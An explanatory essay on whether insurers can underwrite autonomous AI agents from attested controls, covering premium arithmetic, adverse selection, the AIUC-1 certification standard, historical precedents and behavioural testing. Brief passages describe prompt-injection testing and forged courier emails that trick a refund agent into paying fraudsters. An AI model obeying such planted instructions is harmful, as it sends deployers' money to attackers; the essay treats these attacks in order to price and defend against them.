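# Can insurers price the risk of autonomous AI agents from attested controls?

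## How insurers price a risk and what an attested control is

With cyber insurance, a company pays a yearly premium, and the insurer pays the company's costs if attackers break into its computer systems or knock them out. Those costs include ransom payments, lost business, and fees for investigators and lawyers. The world market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to a Munich Re estimate reported in Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Before quoting a price, an insurer asks the applicant about its safeguards, which security specialists call controls. An attested control is a safeguard that the applicant or an auditor says is in place.

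Companies now hand work to AI agents, and some insurers and researchers want to underwrite those agents by checking what controls surround them, charging less where the controls are good and refusing cover where they are missing. If that worked, insurers would do part of a regulator's job. Whether it can work depends on fairly ordinary insurance arithmetic.

### An agent that gives refunds

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal in ordinary language, plans, and acts through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. For example, an online retailer might use an agent to answer customers' messages. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, checks the returns policy and refunds the customer through the payment system without a clerk seeing the case.

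A chatbot without the payment tool can only give wrong answers, but these can still cost the company money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline had to honour. An agent with the payment tool can send the wrong refund itself, and keep doing so until somebody checks the accounts.

The retailer is the deployer, the company that uses the agent. It probably did not build the underlying model, which comes from a model provider. Three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of the business market, by Trout and colleagues' figures. The insurer sells the retailer a policy and then usually passes part of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. In a quota-share contract, the two split premiums and losses in a fixed proportion, so a reinsurer with a half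 share pays $250,000 of a $500,000 claim. The agent can also harm outsiders, such as a customer whose card details it sends to a stranger. Insurers call these outsiders third parties, and their lawsuits are a separate kind of loss from money the retailer loses directly.

### From expected loss to premium

Suppose the agent has a 2% chance in any year of causing a $500,000 loss, perhaps by paying fraudsters over a long weekend. (All the retailer's figures are invented.) The expected loss is the probability times the size of the loss, or 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000 a year. An insurer with a thousand such customers, whose agents fail independently of one another, should expect about twenty claims a year, totaling $10 million. It needs $10,000 a year from each customer just to pay those claims.

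It also has staff and brokers to pay, and it wants a profit. If those take 35% of the premium, the claims have to fit into the other 65%:

premium = $10,000 ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ $15,400

The 35% is a realistic figure for business insurance generally. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) cites a median loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) of 62% for American property and casualty policies in 2018. The median for cyber policies that year was 35%. At that ratio, an expected loss of $10,000 would mean a premium of more than $28,000. Cyber insurance looked very profitable until ransomware arrived. By the end of 2021, the median loss ratio among the largest American cyber insurers was 76.9%.

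Controls enter the premium calculation as multipliers. Trout and colleagues propose a formula that multiplies severity, probability and exposure (how heavily the deployer uses the agent), then adjusts the result for the system's design and safeguards, the deployer's sector, and the risk that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. Suppose one retailer requires a person to approve every refund above $200 and another lets the agent pay refunds of any size without approval. If the first has a 1% yearly chance of the big loss and the second has a 3% chance, their multipliers are 0.5 and 1.5, their expected losses are $5,000 and $15,000, and their premiums are $7,700 and $23,100.

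Many cyber insurers have set prices without using information about the applicant's security. Schneier (2017), in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*, quotes a study of insurers' rate schedules which found that many policies used a simple flat rate. Others adjusted the rate for the firm's revenue, its industry and the amount of cover, and only the more sophisticated ones used the applicant's answers about security.

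### What goes wrong when the insurer cannot see

An insurer that cannot tell the two retailers apart has to charge them both the same. With equal numbers of each, the average price is the original $15,400, which is less than the careless retailer's risk warrants and twice what the careful one's does. A careful retailer may still buy, because a $500,000 loss could put it out of business, but some will decide to go without. If they all do, the insurer collects $15,400 from each remaining customer and pays out $15,000 in claims, leaving $400 to run the business. It raises the price to $23,100, and careful retailers no longer have any policy on the market that they would want. This is adverse selection, the tendency of worse risks to buy cover when the insurer cannot distinguish them from better ones. Trout and colleagues think the danger is high for agents, because two customer-service agents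 that look alike from outside can differ enormously in the filters and human checks around them.

Moral hazard, which arises after a policy is sold, is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. If the approval step costs $8,000 a year in staff time and cuts the expected loss by $10,000, an uninsured retailer should keep it. An insured retailer on a flat premium still pays the $8,000, but the insurer gets the $10,000 saving, so it makes commercial sense for the retailer to switch the step off. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues list moral hazard among the obstacles to using insurance to reduce risk, along with the problem that insurers may not be able to tell client firms apart.

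The traditional remedy for moral hazard is a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, but it works badly here. Approval lowers the yearly chance of a loss by two percentage points, so with a $100,000 deductible it saves the retailer only $2,000 a year in expected costs. The deductible would have to reach $400,000 before the step saved the $8,000 it costs, which would leave the retailer with hardly any insurance. Pricing the control directly is much more attractive. If approval cuts the premium from $23,100 to $7,700, the retailer saves $15,400 by keeping it, but the insurer has to know that the step exists.

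### From proposal form to claim

Underwriting means deciding whether to insure an applicant, at what price and on what conditions. In cyber insurance it begins with a proposal form, often sent through a broker. The applicant gives its revenue, sector and the kinds of personal data it holds, and then answers questions about its controls. Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, collected 68 of these forms from Britain, the United States and Australia and found an average of 26 security questions per form. A few insurers asked fewer than five, and one asked 168.

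Multi-factor authentication (MFA) and least privilege are particularly relevant to what follows. MFA requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code on a phone. Insurers ask about it because it makes a stolen password much less useful. Least privilege means giving a user, program or agent only the access its task requires, which limits the damage a thief or a malfunctioning program can do through that account. The refund agent needs to read an order and repay up to a limit, but it does not need to export the customer list or change where suppliers' payments go. MFA mostly lowers the probability of a loss, while least privilege mostly lowers its size. Only 60% of the 68 forms covered user access control, the heading under which a question about privileges would fall.

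Jeremiah Sahlberg of the security consultancy Tevora says in *Security Leaders Say AI Innovation Comes First. Insurers Are Asking Questions* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers have also started to ask about guidelines for AI use, inventories of AI systems and procedures for evaluating their risk. Tevora sells compliance services, so it has an interest in companies believing this. These questions are more about paperwork than any particular agent. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight it has, and what it can access.

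After receiving the form, the underwriter can interview the applicant, visit, scan its network or order an audit. A small company's premium rarely justifies the expense, so the form may be nearly all the underwriter has. For *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance*, Nurse, Axon and colleagues (2020) discussed these issues with a focus group of twelve professionals based in Britain. A claims specialist said that too many questions put customers off, but "if you don't ask enough questions it comes back to bite you." Some questions are also badly designed. A firm that hires people to attack its own systems every month may have to tick "no" when asked whether it does so quarterly.

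The underwriter then either declines or quotes a premium, a deductible, a limit (the most the insurer will pay) and any conditions. One such condition is having MFA, and Woods and Wolff cite reports of insurers that would not sell a policy without it.

The focus group's members said that they collected little or nothing between sale and renewal. A policyholder typically had to tell them about buying another company only if the purchase exceeded a threshold of perhaps 15% of revenue, so a university could buy a small payment processor and the insurer might never hear of it. Insurers could learn almost as little at renewal. One underwriter had received renewal applications from large clients that stated only whether the business had changed and whether it had made claims. Someone in the group argued that a company with no security improvements in twelve months ought to pay more, since attackers'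 methods will have advanced. The immediate reply was that no insurer could sustain the increase, because a competitor would offer last year's price. Twelve people in 2020 are a small sample, but other insurers probably faced the same competition.

Once a company makes a claim, the insurer can ask for almost anything, and it compares the company's answers on the application form with what the company was actually doing. If they don't match, the insurer can have grounds for refusing to pay.

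### Ways of checking an answer

The cheapest evidence about a control is self-attestation, a statement by the applicant that nobody else checks. The retailer writes that a person approves all refunds above $200. Its risk manager may believe this, not knowing that an engineer turned the step off in the spring to clear a backlog. Some questions also lead applicants to guess. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) gives the example of asking a company how much it spends on IT security each year.

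The outside scan is the next level of evidence up. The insurer takes the applicant's email domain and runs software that looks for weaknesses visible from the internet. The scan takes minutes and needs no help from the applicant, but it cannot detect a refund limit inside the retailer's own systems. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment* extends outside evidence to customer reviews and reports that some measures drawn from a firm's reviews are significantly related to its cyber risk. These measures are good information for pricing but useless for oversight, because improving a firm's reviews does not stop hackers.

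In an independent audit, an outside expert inspects the company. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* reports that in the market's early days insurers followed the application form with a top-to-bottom inspection of networks, procedures and even hiring, which let them tell high risks from low ones. Around then AIG gave a 25% discount to customers who passed a certified audit, according to Woods and Wolff. They also quote one insurer's estimate from 2000 that the best performers spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar on helping clients reduce the chance of a loss. On the retailer's $15,400 policy, that would be up to $4,600 of the $5,400 available for all expenses and profit. Insurers dropped the practice when they began selling to smaller firms because it used too much of the premium.

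Continuous measurement, the highest level, collects data directly from the systems all year round. Google or Microsoft can show an insurer whether a customer has MFA switched on, so the insurer doesn't have to take the customer's word for it. Trout and colleagues hope that model providers will eventually do the same for agents, reporting which tools an agent calls and whether human checkpoints operate as designed. For the retailer, the provider could supply a log showing an approval for every refund over $200.

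According to Woods and Wolff, cyber insurers began with audits, moved to questionnaires, which are weaker evidence, when competition for customers grew, and later added scans and links to cloud companies. Many insurers with a direct feed of security data still require the questionnaire, perhaps because software cannot observe how a company governs itself, or because a signed statement is useful in a court case.

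### What a control has to do

An insurer that wants to price the refund agent from its approval step needs a yes to each of these questions:

1. Does the control predict losses? A multiplier of 0.5 is right only if retailers with an approval step really do lose half as much as the average.
2. Does it vary between applicants? Once every retailer has the step, the question no longer separates good risks from bad, however many losses the step prevents.
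3. Is the report of it true?
4. Does it stay true? Somebody can raise the limit from $200 to $2,000 before Christmas, and the premium will not move until renewal.

A yes to all of them gives the insurer a sound price, and it could make a decent living charging careless retailers more and paying their claims. Nobody need become any safer. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry think tank, has more than this in mind when it calls cyber insurance a "potentially powerful, though still under-realised, governance mechanism". For insurance to oversee agents, three more things have to hold:

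5. Do the insurer's terms change behaviour? Trout and colleagues put cyber insurers' discounts for excellent security at up to 25%. Off a $23,100 premium that is about $5,800, which does not cover an approval step costing $8,000.
6. Do the harms reach an insurer at all? If the policy excludes a loss, or the injured person never sues, the insurer pays nothing and has no reason to charge for the danger.
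7. Can the losses be pooled? A thousand retailers with independent agents produce twenty claims in an ordinary year. If all thousand run on one model, and a faulty update makes every agent overpay in the same week, the insurer owes $500 million and has collected $15.4 million.

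## The case for overseeing AI agents through underwriting

The hopeful answer to those seven questions comes from a theory that two law professors developed for cars, houses and factories. In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that private insurers can sometimes make people safer than government regulators can. Economists usually expect the reverse, because of moral hazard. Ben-Shahar and Logue also wrote a shorter version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that sets out the steps of the argument plainly.

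### Why an insurer would want safer customers

The case for underwriting begins with the claim that insurers have better information about risk than regulators or courts. A regulator who wants retailers to limit their refund agents has to know how much harm a limit prevents and what it costs. Government inspectors see a small sample of firms and aren't paid more for getting the answer right. Judges know only what the parties to a lawsuit present. An insurer sees every claim its customers make, can pool data with other insurers, and loses money if it misjudges the risk.

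The insurer also has a motive to prevent losses, because once the retailer has paid its premium, the insurer keeps the money it would have paid out for any covered loss that doesn't happen. Competition for customers strengthens that motive. Suppose a nightly check of the refund log costs the retailer $1,000 a year and cuts its expected loss by $4,000. An insurer that requires the check can take $4,000 off the premium and keep the same margin, leaving the retailer $3,000 better off than with a rival that doesn't require it.

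Insurance pricing lets firms with different costs make different choices. A regulator who requires human approval of large refunds makes one retailer spend $8,000 a year and another spend $30,000. If an insurer instead charges $15,400 more without the approval step, the first retailer can add the step and the second can pay the higher premium. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare the extra premium to a tax on expected harm. They add that policyholders know which precautions they have taken but often don't know how much each one is worth until an insurer prices it.

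Applicants might lie. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend checking answers only after a claim, since the insurer can then cancel the policy of anyone who lied. If a thousand retailers file twenty claims a year, the insurer investigates only those twenty, and the threat of cancellation should keep the other 980 honest. That threat deters people who know they are lying, but it does much less about a risk manager who doesn't know that an engineer switched off the approval step. Ben-Shahar and Logue also concede that an insurer could write vague questions on purpose, to have an excuse for not paying.

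Finally, the theory needs working liability law, so that the harm costs the policyholder money. In some American states, people hurt in car accidents claim mainly on their own insurance, so a driver's insurer has no reason to charge for the danger to others. It may even favour heavy vehicles, because they protect the people inside. In states where careless drivers are liable, their insurers pay for the injuries they cause to others and charge more for heavy vehicles. Similarly, the retailer's insurer will care about leaked card details only if customers can make the retailer pay for the leak.

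Workers' compensation is probably the best real example in the Cato Institute version. American states make employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault and require them to buy insurance, and insurers raise the premiums of employers whose workers get hurt more often. The Cato version cites direct evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. Small firms presumably have too few accidents for their records to be a reliable guide to their risk.

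In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) collects cases in which insurers reduced harm and cases in which they failed to, and attributes the difference to distortions in particular markets. One is judgment-proofness, where a firm has too little money to pay what a court would award, so it has little reason to prevent the damage or insure against it. Competition between insurers can also distort the result.

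### A standard, an audit and a discount

Trout and colleagues want insurers to play this role for AI agents. Their lead author, who also wrote the 2025 article, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that publishes a standard for agents called AIUC-1 and sells insurance alongside it. They disclose in a footnote that three of them are AIUC employees, but their list of affiliations shows four, two of them founders. The other thirty-three come from insurers, brokers, universities, policy institutes, Anthropic and OpenAI, and according to a note in the paper, each author does not necessarily endorse every claim.

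Trout and colleagues argue that an insurer cannot wait for claims data. By their figures, the length of task that a coding agent can finish unaided doubles roughly every four months, so last year's losses come from a product that has since changed a great deal. An index from AIUC gives some idea of the effect on prices. From 2023 to 2025, AI incidents grew about 100% a year and usage about 350%, so incidents per unit of usage fell by roughly 80%. An insurer that had set its price per task from the 2023 rate would have assumed about five times the actual incident rate by 2025. It might still have lost money if, as Trout and colleagues think, the worst single incidents are getting costlier. They call the data too noisy for strong conclusions, which seems right for an index that mixes incident databases, lawsuits and message counts.

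Proponents want underwriters to examine the safeguards in each deployment. Under their proposal, a published standard lists the safeguards an agent must have, and insurers won't cover an agent that lacks them. An auditor certifies that the safeguards exist. Deployers pay lower premiums if they exceed the minimum or their agents do well in performance evaluations. If a deployer lets its certificate lapse, the insurer has grounds to refuse a claim. When something goes wrong, investigators use logs required by the standard to find the cause, and the standard's writers add a rule against it.

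For the refund agent, one turn of that loop might begin with a standard that requires a record of every tool call and a cap on refunds without approval. The auditor confirms that the retailer has both. In March, fraudsters send forged emails from a courier, and the agent refunds $60,000 for parcels that had arrived. Investigators see from the log that the agent never looked at the tracking data. By summer, the standard requires agents to check delivery complaints against the courier's own records, and 999 other retailers fix a weakness that had cost only one retailer money.

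No single retailer would have paid for that research, since most of the benefit goes to its competitors. An insurer that covers many retailers might. Ben-Shahar and Logue give a similar example in LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so it also deters them from stealing cars that don't. Insurers often give a 20% discount for fitting one.

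Consultants could write standards and audit agents without any insurer. By one estimate that Trout and colleagues cite, more than 500 firms sell AI assurance in Britain alone. Few if any are accredited by the national accreditation service. An insurer that approves a dangerous agent has to pay the resulting claims, while a consultant would keep the fee. This is a good reason to trust insurers over consultants about losses that lead to claims, but not about other harms.

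Trout and colleagues do not expect the market to build this by itself. Insurers like to keep their loss data private, and they relax their requirements when competing hard for customers. Trout and colleagues therefore want reinsurers and industry bodies to insist on minimum safeguards. They think cyber insurers could have blunted the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021 by demanding MFA much earlier.

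### AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs policy

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). Its standard has more than fifty controls under six headings (safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society), as the security executive Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

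Some of the controls are concrete. For hallucinations, the false answers that a model makes up, AIUC-1 prescribes filters that compare the agent's answer with its source material, and citations that users can see. *What is AIUC-1*, from the consultancy CompliancePoint, lists more, such as logging the system's actions and telling people that they are talking to an AI. Others are much looser. A company has to "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse, and Zeltser warns buyers that documentation alone can satisfy the parts of the standard that depend on judgement. CompliancePoint thinks a company with AI governance already in place may be able to get certified in five to ten weeks.

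The older standards are vaguer. ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, does not mention hallucinations, and ISO will probably revise it about every five years. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework recommends safeguards against hallucinations but has no certificate. AIUC revises its standard, AIUC-1, quarterly and sets minimum scores for agents. Trout and colleagues make this comparison in the passage that carries the conflict-of-interest footnote. They admit that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than its rivals and "something of a moving target".

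Certification involves both AIUC and an outside auditor. According to Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited, AIUC starts by helping the applicant fix whatever is missing. AIUC then tests the agent, for example with prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent will read) and with attempts to make it leak data or misuse its tools. Schellman then examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns every year. Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind also audit against AIUC-1, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation.

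A January 2026 revision of AIUC-1 clarified existing requirements and added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). The next month ElevenLabs, a voice-agent startup valued at $11 billion, announced what it called the first insurance policy specifically for AI agents. Its agents had undergone more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other hostile tests for the certificate, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The policy applies to agents that ElevenLabs's customers deploy. It covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, and traditional insurers back it, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

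The policy is evidence that insurers will accept a certificate as grounds for cover, but not yet that the certificate predicts losses. Showing that would take years of claims or a very large number of customers. The number of tests doesn't show it either. KPMG (2026) announced a certificate for one of its own agent platforms after more than 900 tests, but an underwriter would want to know how many of the 900 or the 5,000 tests the agents failed, and how badly.

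Zeltser is more worried about who does the testing. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears, and if traditional insurers are behind the policy, a good part may fall on them. Those insurers could drop AIUC if its certificates proved worthless, but they would have to lose money first.

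The vendor also chooses which agent, tools and data flows to submit for certification, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". A retailer that connects a certified voice agent to its own payment system may be running a combination that nobody has tested. AIUC itself recommended to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that assurance for risky uses should be specific to the deployment and refreshed as appropriate. A vendor's product certificate does not meet that recommendation by itself.

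Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that AIUC has since partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, on an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. The AICPA already governs SOC 2, the audit that many software companies undergo to reassure customers about security. The partnership might eventually answer part of Zeltser's complaint that AIUC-1 rests on AIUC's own authority.

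### Electricity, anaesthesia and nuclear power

AIUC-1 is too new to have a track record, so Trout and colleagues rely heavily on history. In 1894 property insurers, alarmed by electrical fires, founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test electrical equipment. Insurers and shops began to look for the UL mark, and electrical codes later required certified products.

Their figures concern a much later episode. In 1995, UL investigated arc-fault interrupters, which cut the power when faulty wiring sparks. It published a standard in 1996, and the American electrical code required the devices from 1999. Government engineers estimated that the devices could prevent half or more of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. That is well short of half, perhaps because many older homes never got the devices. Houses and appliances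 also changed in many other ways over those 23 years.

It is also hard to credit insurance prices for the fall. Builders fitted interrupters because a code required them, and insurers no longer fund UL. Insurers do still influence codes. They grade how rigorously each community enforces them and price accordingly, which gives local governments a reason to adopt them, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. UL is therefore a good precedent for insurers starting a standard that governments later make compulsory, but a rather poor one for premium discounts.

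Anaesthesia fits the proposal much better. Malpractice premiums for American anaesthetists rose in the 1970s. In response, their professional society and the insurers collected confidential files on settled claims and studied what had gone wrong. They turned the lessons into recommended practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25% for doctors who adopted them. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Over the same period, the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

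Trout and colleagues report that many people regard the claims project as a major driver of this, but other changes also contributed. In the same years, hospitals adopted pulse oximeters, which measure the oxygen in a patient's blood through a fingertip, and anaesthetic drugs and training improved. The effect of the discount is hard to separate from that of the new equipment, because an insurer that rewards good practice may be paying doctors to adopt equipment they were about to adopt anyway. The 56% and 32% are also shares of all claims, and the share that is severe can fall because minor claims have increased. Still, claims data led to safety rules and insurers paid people to follow them, which is the loop proposed for AI agents.

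Nuclear insurers in the 1970s had almost no accidents to base their estimates on. They put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor runs, while a government report of the time put it at 1 in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. This result supports the idea that engineers can price a risk without a long claims history.

The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 then showed nuclear operators that they faced large uninsured losses. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, pools incident data, and is backed by an industry mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). Plants that did well got premium discounts, and serious incidents declined sharply. But government regulators were also watching these plants, and each operator knew that another accident anywhere could end the industry.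 Nuclear plants are also few and valuable enough to justify extensive inspection, while a retailer paying $15,400 a year pays too little to fund a team of resident engineers.

All three hazards changed little while people studied them. A patient who stopped breathing in 1975 needed oxygen as quickly as one in 1995, so old claims files remained useful. UL and the code writers took four years to go from an investigation to a requirement. At the rate Trout and colleagues give, an agent's task length would double twelve times in that period.

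They acknowledge this but suggest that insurers might learn much faster about AI agents, because developers go from building a system to learning from its use in about eight months, against roughly ten years for cars and fifty for nuclear plants. They offer this as a possibility, not a prediction. It depends on whether the lessons carry over from one generation of agents to the next. Least privilege probably does, because an agent that cannot change where suppliers' payments go cannot misdirect them, whichever model it runs on. But a filter that catches this spring's prompt injections may be useless by autumn. An insurer that gave equal discounts for both would soon be giving too large a discount for the filter.

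### Licensing the checkers

Insurers have a hard time seeing what their customers do with AI, whereas electricians can inspect wiring and engineers can inspect a reactor. CSIS calls this lack of visibility the most fundamental obstacle. Insurers do not know which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether the controls it claims to have exist. CSIS thinks cyber insurance had the same problem and grew over about twenty years "without ever developing the verification infrastructure" needed to reduce customers' risk as well as price it.

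"Without ever" is too strong, because some early cyber insurers inspected their customers thoroughly and many now scan them. CSIS also says that, during roughly the same years, cyber underwriters' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice. Both statements can be true only if companies mostly did what the forms asked without anyone checking.

CSIS wants governments to license independent verification organisations, private firms that would check AI systems against auditable standards. In Trout and colleagues' version, each verifier writes its own standard and the government can revoke its licence. Audits are voluntary, but if a product passes, its developer or deployer gains a legal presumption of having taken proper care. That presumption would help in a lawsuit, so developers and deployers have a reason to pay for audits. An underwriter could then rely on the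 verifier's report much as a mortgage lender relies on a surveyor's.

The developer still picks the verifier and will be tempted to pick an easy one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this conflict of interest its main objection to the licensing proposals. It would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurer risks its own money on the assessment. Its argument concerns the companies that build the most advanced models, but a retailer or a vendor of agents that hires its own auditor has the same conflict. The two ideas could also be combined by having the insurer choose from a list of licensed verifiers, and the licence would give some protection against an insurer that picked the cheapest.

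CSIS acknowledges some discomfort with this approach, because underwriters are unelected and their job is to limit the insurer's losses, which may not be the losses the public cares about most. It argues that legislation, the alternative, has usually been slow or absent. American legislators debated cybersecurity from the mid-1990s into the 2020s and passed laws for only a few sectors. So far, however, insurers have been withdrawing from AI risk. By April 2026, state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, and a company without AI cover does not have to meet an underwriter's requirements for AI.

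## The case for pricing agents by what they do

An insurer that cannot see a retailer's controls can still find out what the retailer's agent does. It could send a copy of the refund agent a few thousand forged complaints and count how many the agent pays, or it could read the log of last month's refunds. On this view, insurers should base the price on the agent's measured behaviour and give much less weight to the owner's account of its safeguards.

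A test of the whole agent measures the combined effect of all its working controls, so the insurer doesn't need to know how much each one reduces the risk. If someone has turned off the approval step for large refunds, the test will reveal it, because the agent will pay them. Software is also unusually easy to test. Unlike a motor insurer, which can't keep crashing a customer's lorries, an agent's insurer can run it 10,000 times for the price of the computing.

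### The premium formula, term by term

Trout and colleagues want certificates and audits as well, but measured behaviour does most of the work in their premium formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident. Insurers can estimate some of it from older kinds of loss, since a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal bill as an employee who does it. For the rest, Trout and colleagues propose red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. They look for the most sensitive data the agent will leak or the largest payment it will send to a stranger. The worst result they find is a lower bound on severity, because a cleverer team might have done more damage, though Trout and colleagues think it is an upper bound. A hard limit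 in the payment system is a better upper bound. If the bank rejects any transfer above $2,000 from the agent's account, no attacker can get the agent to send more than that in a single transfer.

Probability is the chance that the agent fails each time it does a task. Until there are enough claims to estimate it, Trout and colleagues would use performance evaluations, which test how often a system fails under the conditions it will meet in use. Benchmarks, the standard test suites used to rank models, are too unrealistic to price a particular deployment. An evaluation of the refund agent would use the retailer's returns policy and order system, with a realistic mix of honest and dishonest customers.

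Exposure is the amount of use. Insurers usually estimate it from revenue, so two retailers with equal revenue would pay the same price even if one's agent handles 100,000 refund requests a year and the other's handles 5,000. Trout and colleagues would rather collect usage data from the model provider, much as insurers of commercial vehicles collect driving data from a device in the cab. The provider could report how many calls the agent makes, which model version it runs on, whether the content filter is on, and how often the agent makes payments or runs code. It could also report the kinds of answers the agent gives, so the insurer would notice if a customer-service agent had started giving financial advice.

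The system specification term adjusts the price for design and safeguards. Some defences against prompt injection, such as CaMeL, keep the data an agent reads separate from the instructions it follows, which guarantees protection against certain attacks. Others scan for suspicious text, which an inventive attacker can disguise. Trout and colleagues want a bigger discount for the first kind, and point out that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports. The sector term makes the same agent more expensive to insure at a brokerage than at a warehouse. They are least sure how to estimate the accumulation loading, which accounts for causes that hit many policyholders at once.

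An insurer using this formula could easily count a safeguard twice. If evaluators test the refund agent with its fraud filter running, the filter already lowers the measured failure rate and therefore the premium. A discount for having the filter would lower the premium again. To avoid this, the insurer would have to limit discounts to things the tests don't measure, such as how fast the retailer's staff can shut the agent down.

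### How many tests a price needs

Suppose the refund agent handles 100,000 requests a year, wrongly pays 2 in every 10,000, and loses $300 each time. That makes 20 failures and an expected loss of $6,000. If expenses and profit take 30% of the premium, and the other multipliers are all 1, then

premium = $6,000 ÷ (1 − 0.30) ≈ $8,600

The calculation is easy once the failure rate is known, but showing that the rate is low takes many tests. If the true rate were exactly 2 in 10,000, the chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row would be 0.9998ⁿ, which drops to 5% at about 15,000 tests. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 2 in 10,000 therefore has to run about 15,000 tests and see no failures. A single failure raises the requirement to about 24,000. An agent whose true rate is 1 in 10,000, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of passing all 15,000 tests.

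The 5,000-odd tests behind ElevenLabs's certificate were hostile, so they did not measure everyday failure. Even 5,000 realistic tests without a failure would only rule out failure rates above 6 in 10,000, and at that rate the retailer's premium would be $25,700. The tests also have to differ from one another, because 15,000 rewordings of the broken-kettle complaint would mostly measure how the agent handles that type of complaint.

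An insurer can tolerate this for small losses, because it needs a reasonable estimate more than a proof, and with a thousand customers, some of its errors will cancel out. Large, rare losses are a much bigger problem. The earlier 2% yearly chance of a $500,000 loss, spread over 100,000 requests, is one disaster in 5 million requests. Showing that the rate is no higher would take about 15 million tests without a disaster. At one cent each, they would cost $150,000, roughly ten times the $15,400 premium. The rare disaster also makes up more of the expected loss, at $10,000 against $6,000 from all the small mistakes.

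Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by splitting the disaster into steps. They might send the agent several hundred forged courier emails to measure how often it falls for one, then multiply that rate by the number of such attempts a retailer should expect in a year. The rate is easy to measure, but the number of attempts has to come from crime data and will change once fraudsters learn which agents pay.

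### From a trace to a claim

The other source of evidence is the agent's real work, recorded as a trace of its messages and tool calls during a task. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes trace-economic underwriting, a set of fixed rules that turn a trace into an expected insurance claim. The method prices each combination of customer, task and trace separately, because the same command to delete a database is harmless on a test machine but ruinous at a bank.

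The rules start by sorting each action into a class, such as reading, writing, running code, sending a message, changing a database, moving money or deleting. The software does this by matching words in the log, so it can mistake a coding task about invoices for a financial one. Each action then gets a score on five dimensions:

- Irreversibility (α) runs from 0 for reading a file, through 0.10 for editing a file with saved earlier versions and 0.90 for a completed payment, to 1 for a permanent deletion.
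- Blast radius (β) is how many files, records or outside parties the action affects.
- Uncertainty (γ) is how unsure the agent is, ideally judged by whether it would choose the same action if run again.
- Timing (δ) is where in the task the action comes.
- Attribution (ε) is how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss.

The score for one action is

r = α × (w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε)

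where σ squeezes the blast radius into a number between 0 and 1, and the weights depend on the type of work. For coding, the largest weight goes to blast radius, and for finance to attribution.

The score is multiplied by irreversibility, which is zero for reading, so reading always scores zero. That seems wrong for private data, because reading a medical record can't be undone. Xu and colleagues sorted 10,037 public cyber incidents into their own categories of loss, and 93% involved exposure of private or secret information. Under their rules, an agent that emails a medical record to a stranger would score above zero, but one that only opens the record without a legitimate reason would score zero.

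The score for the whole trace is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average score of the worst actions, so that fifty harmless actions don't hide one dangerous one. In the worked example, a coding agent fixes a date error and then converts a company's live database without a trial run. Eight of its ten actions score zero, the code edit scores 0.081 and the database conversion scores 0.621. The trace score is 0.290, which a standard S-shaped curve turns into a 22% chance of failure.

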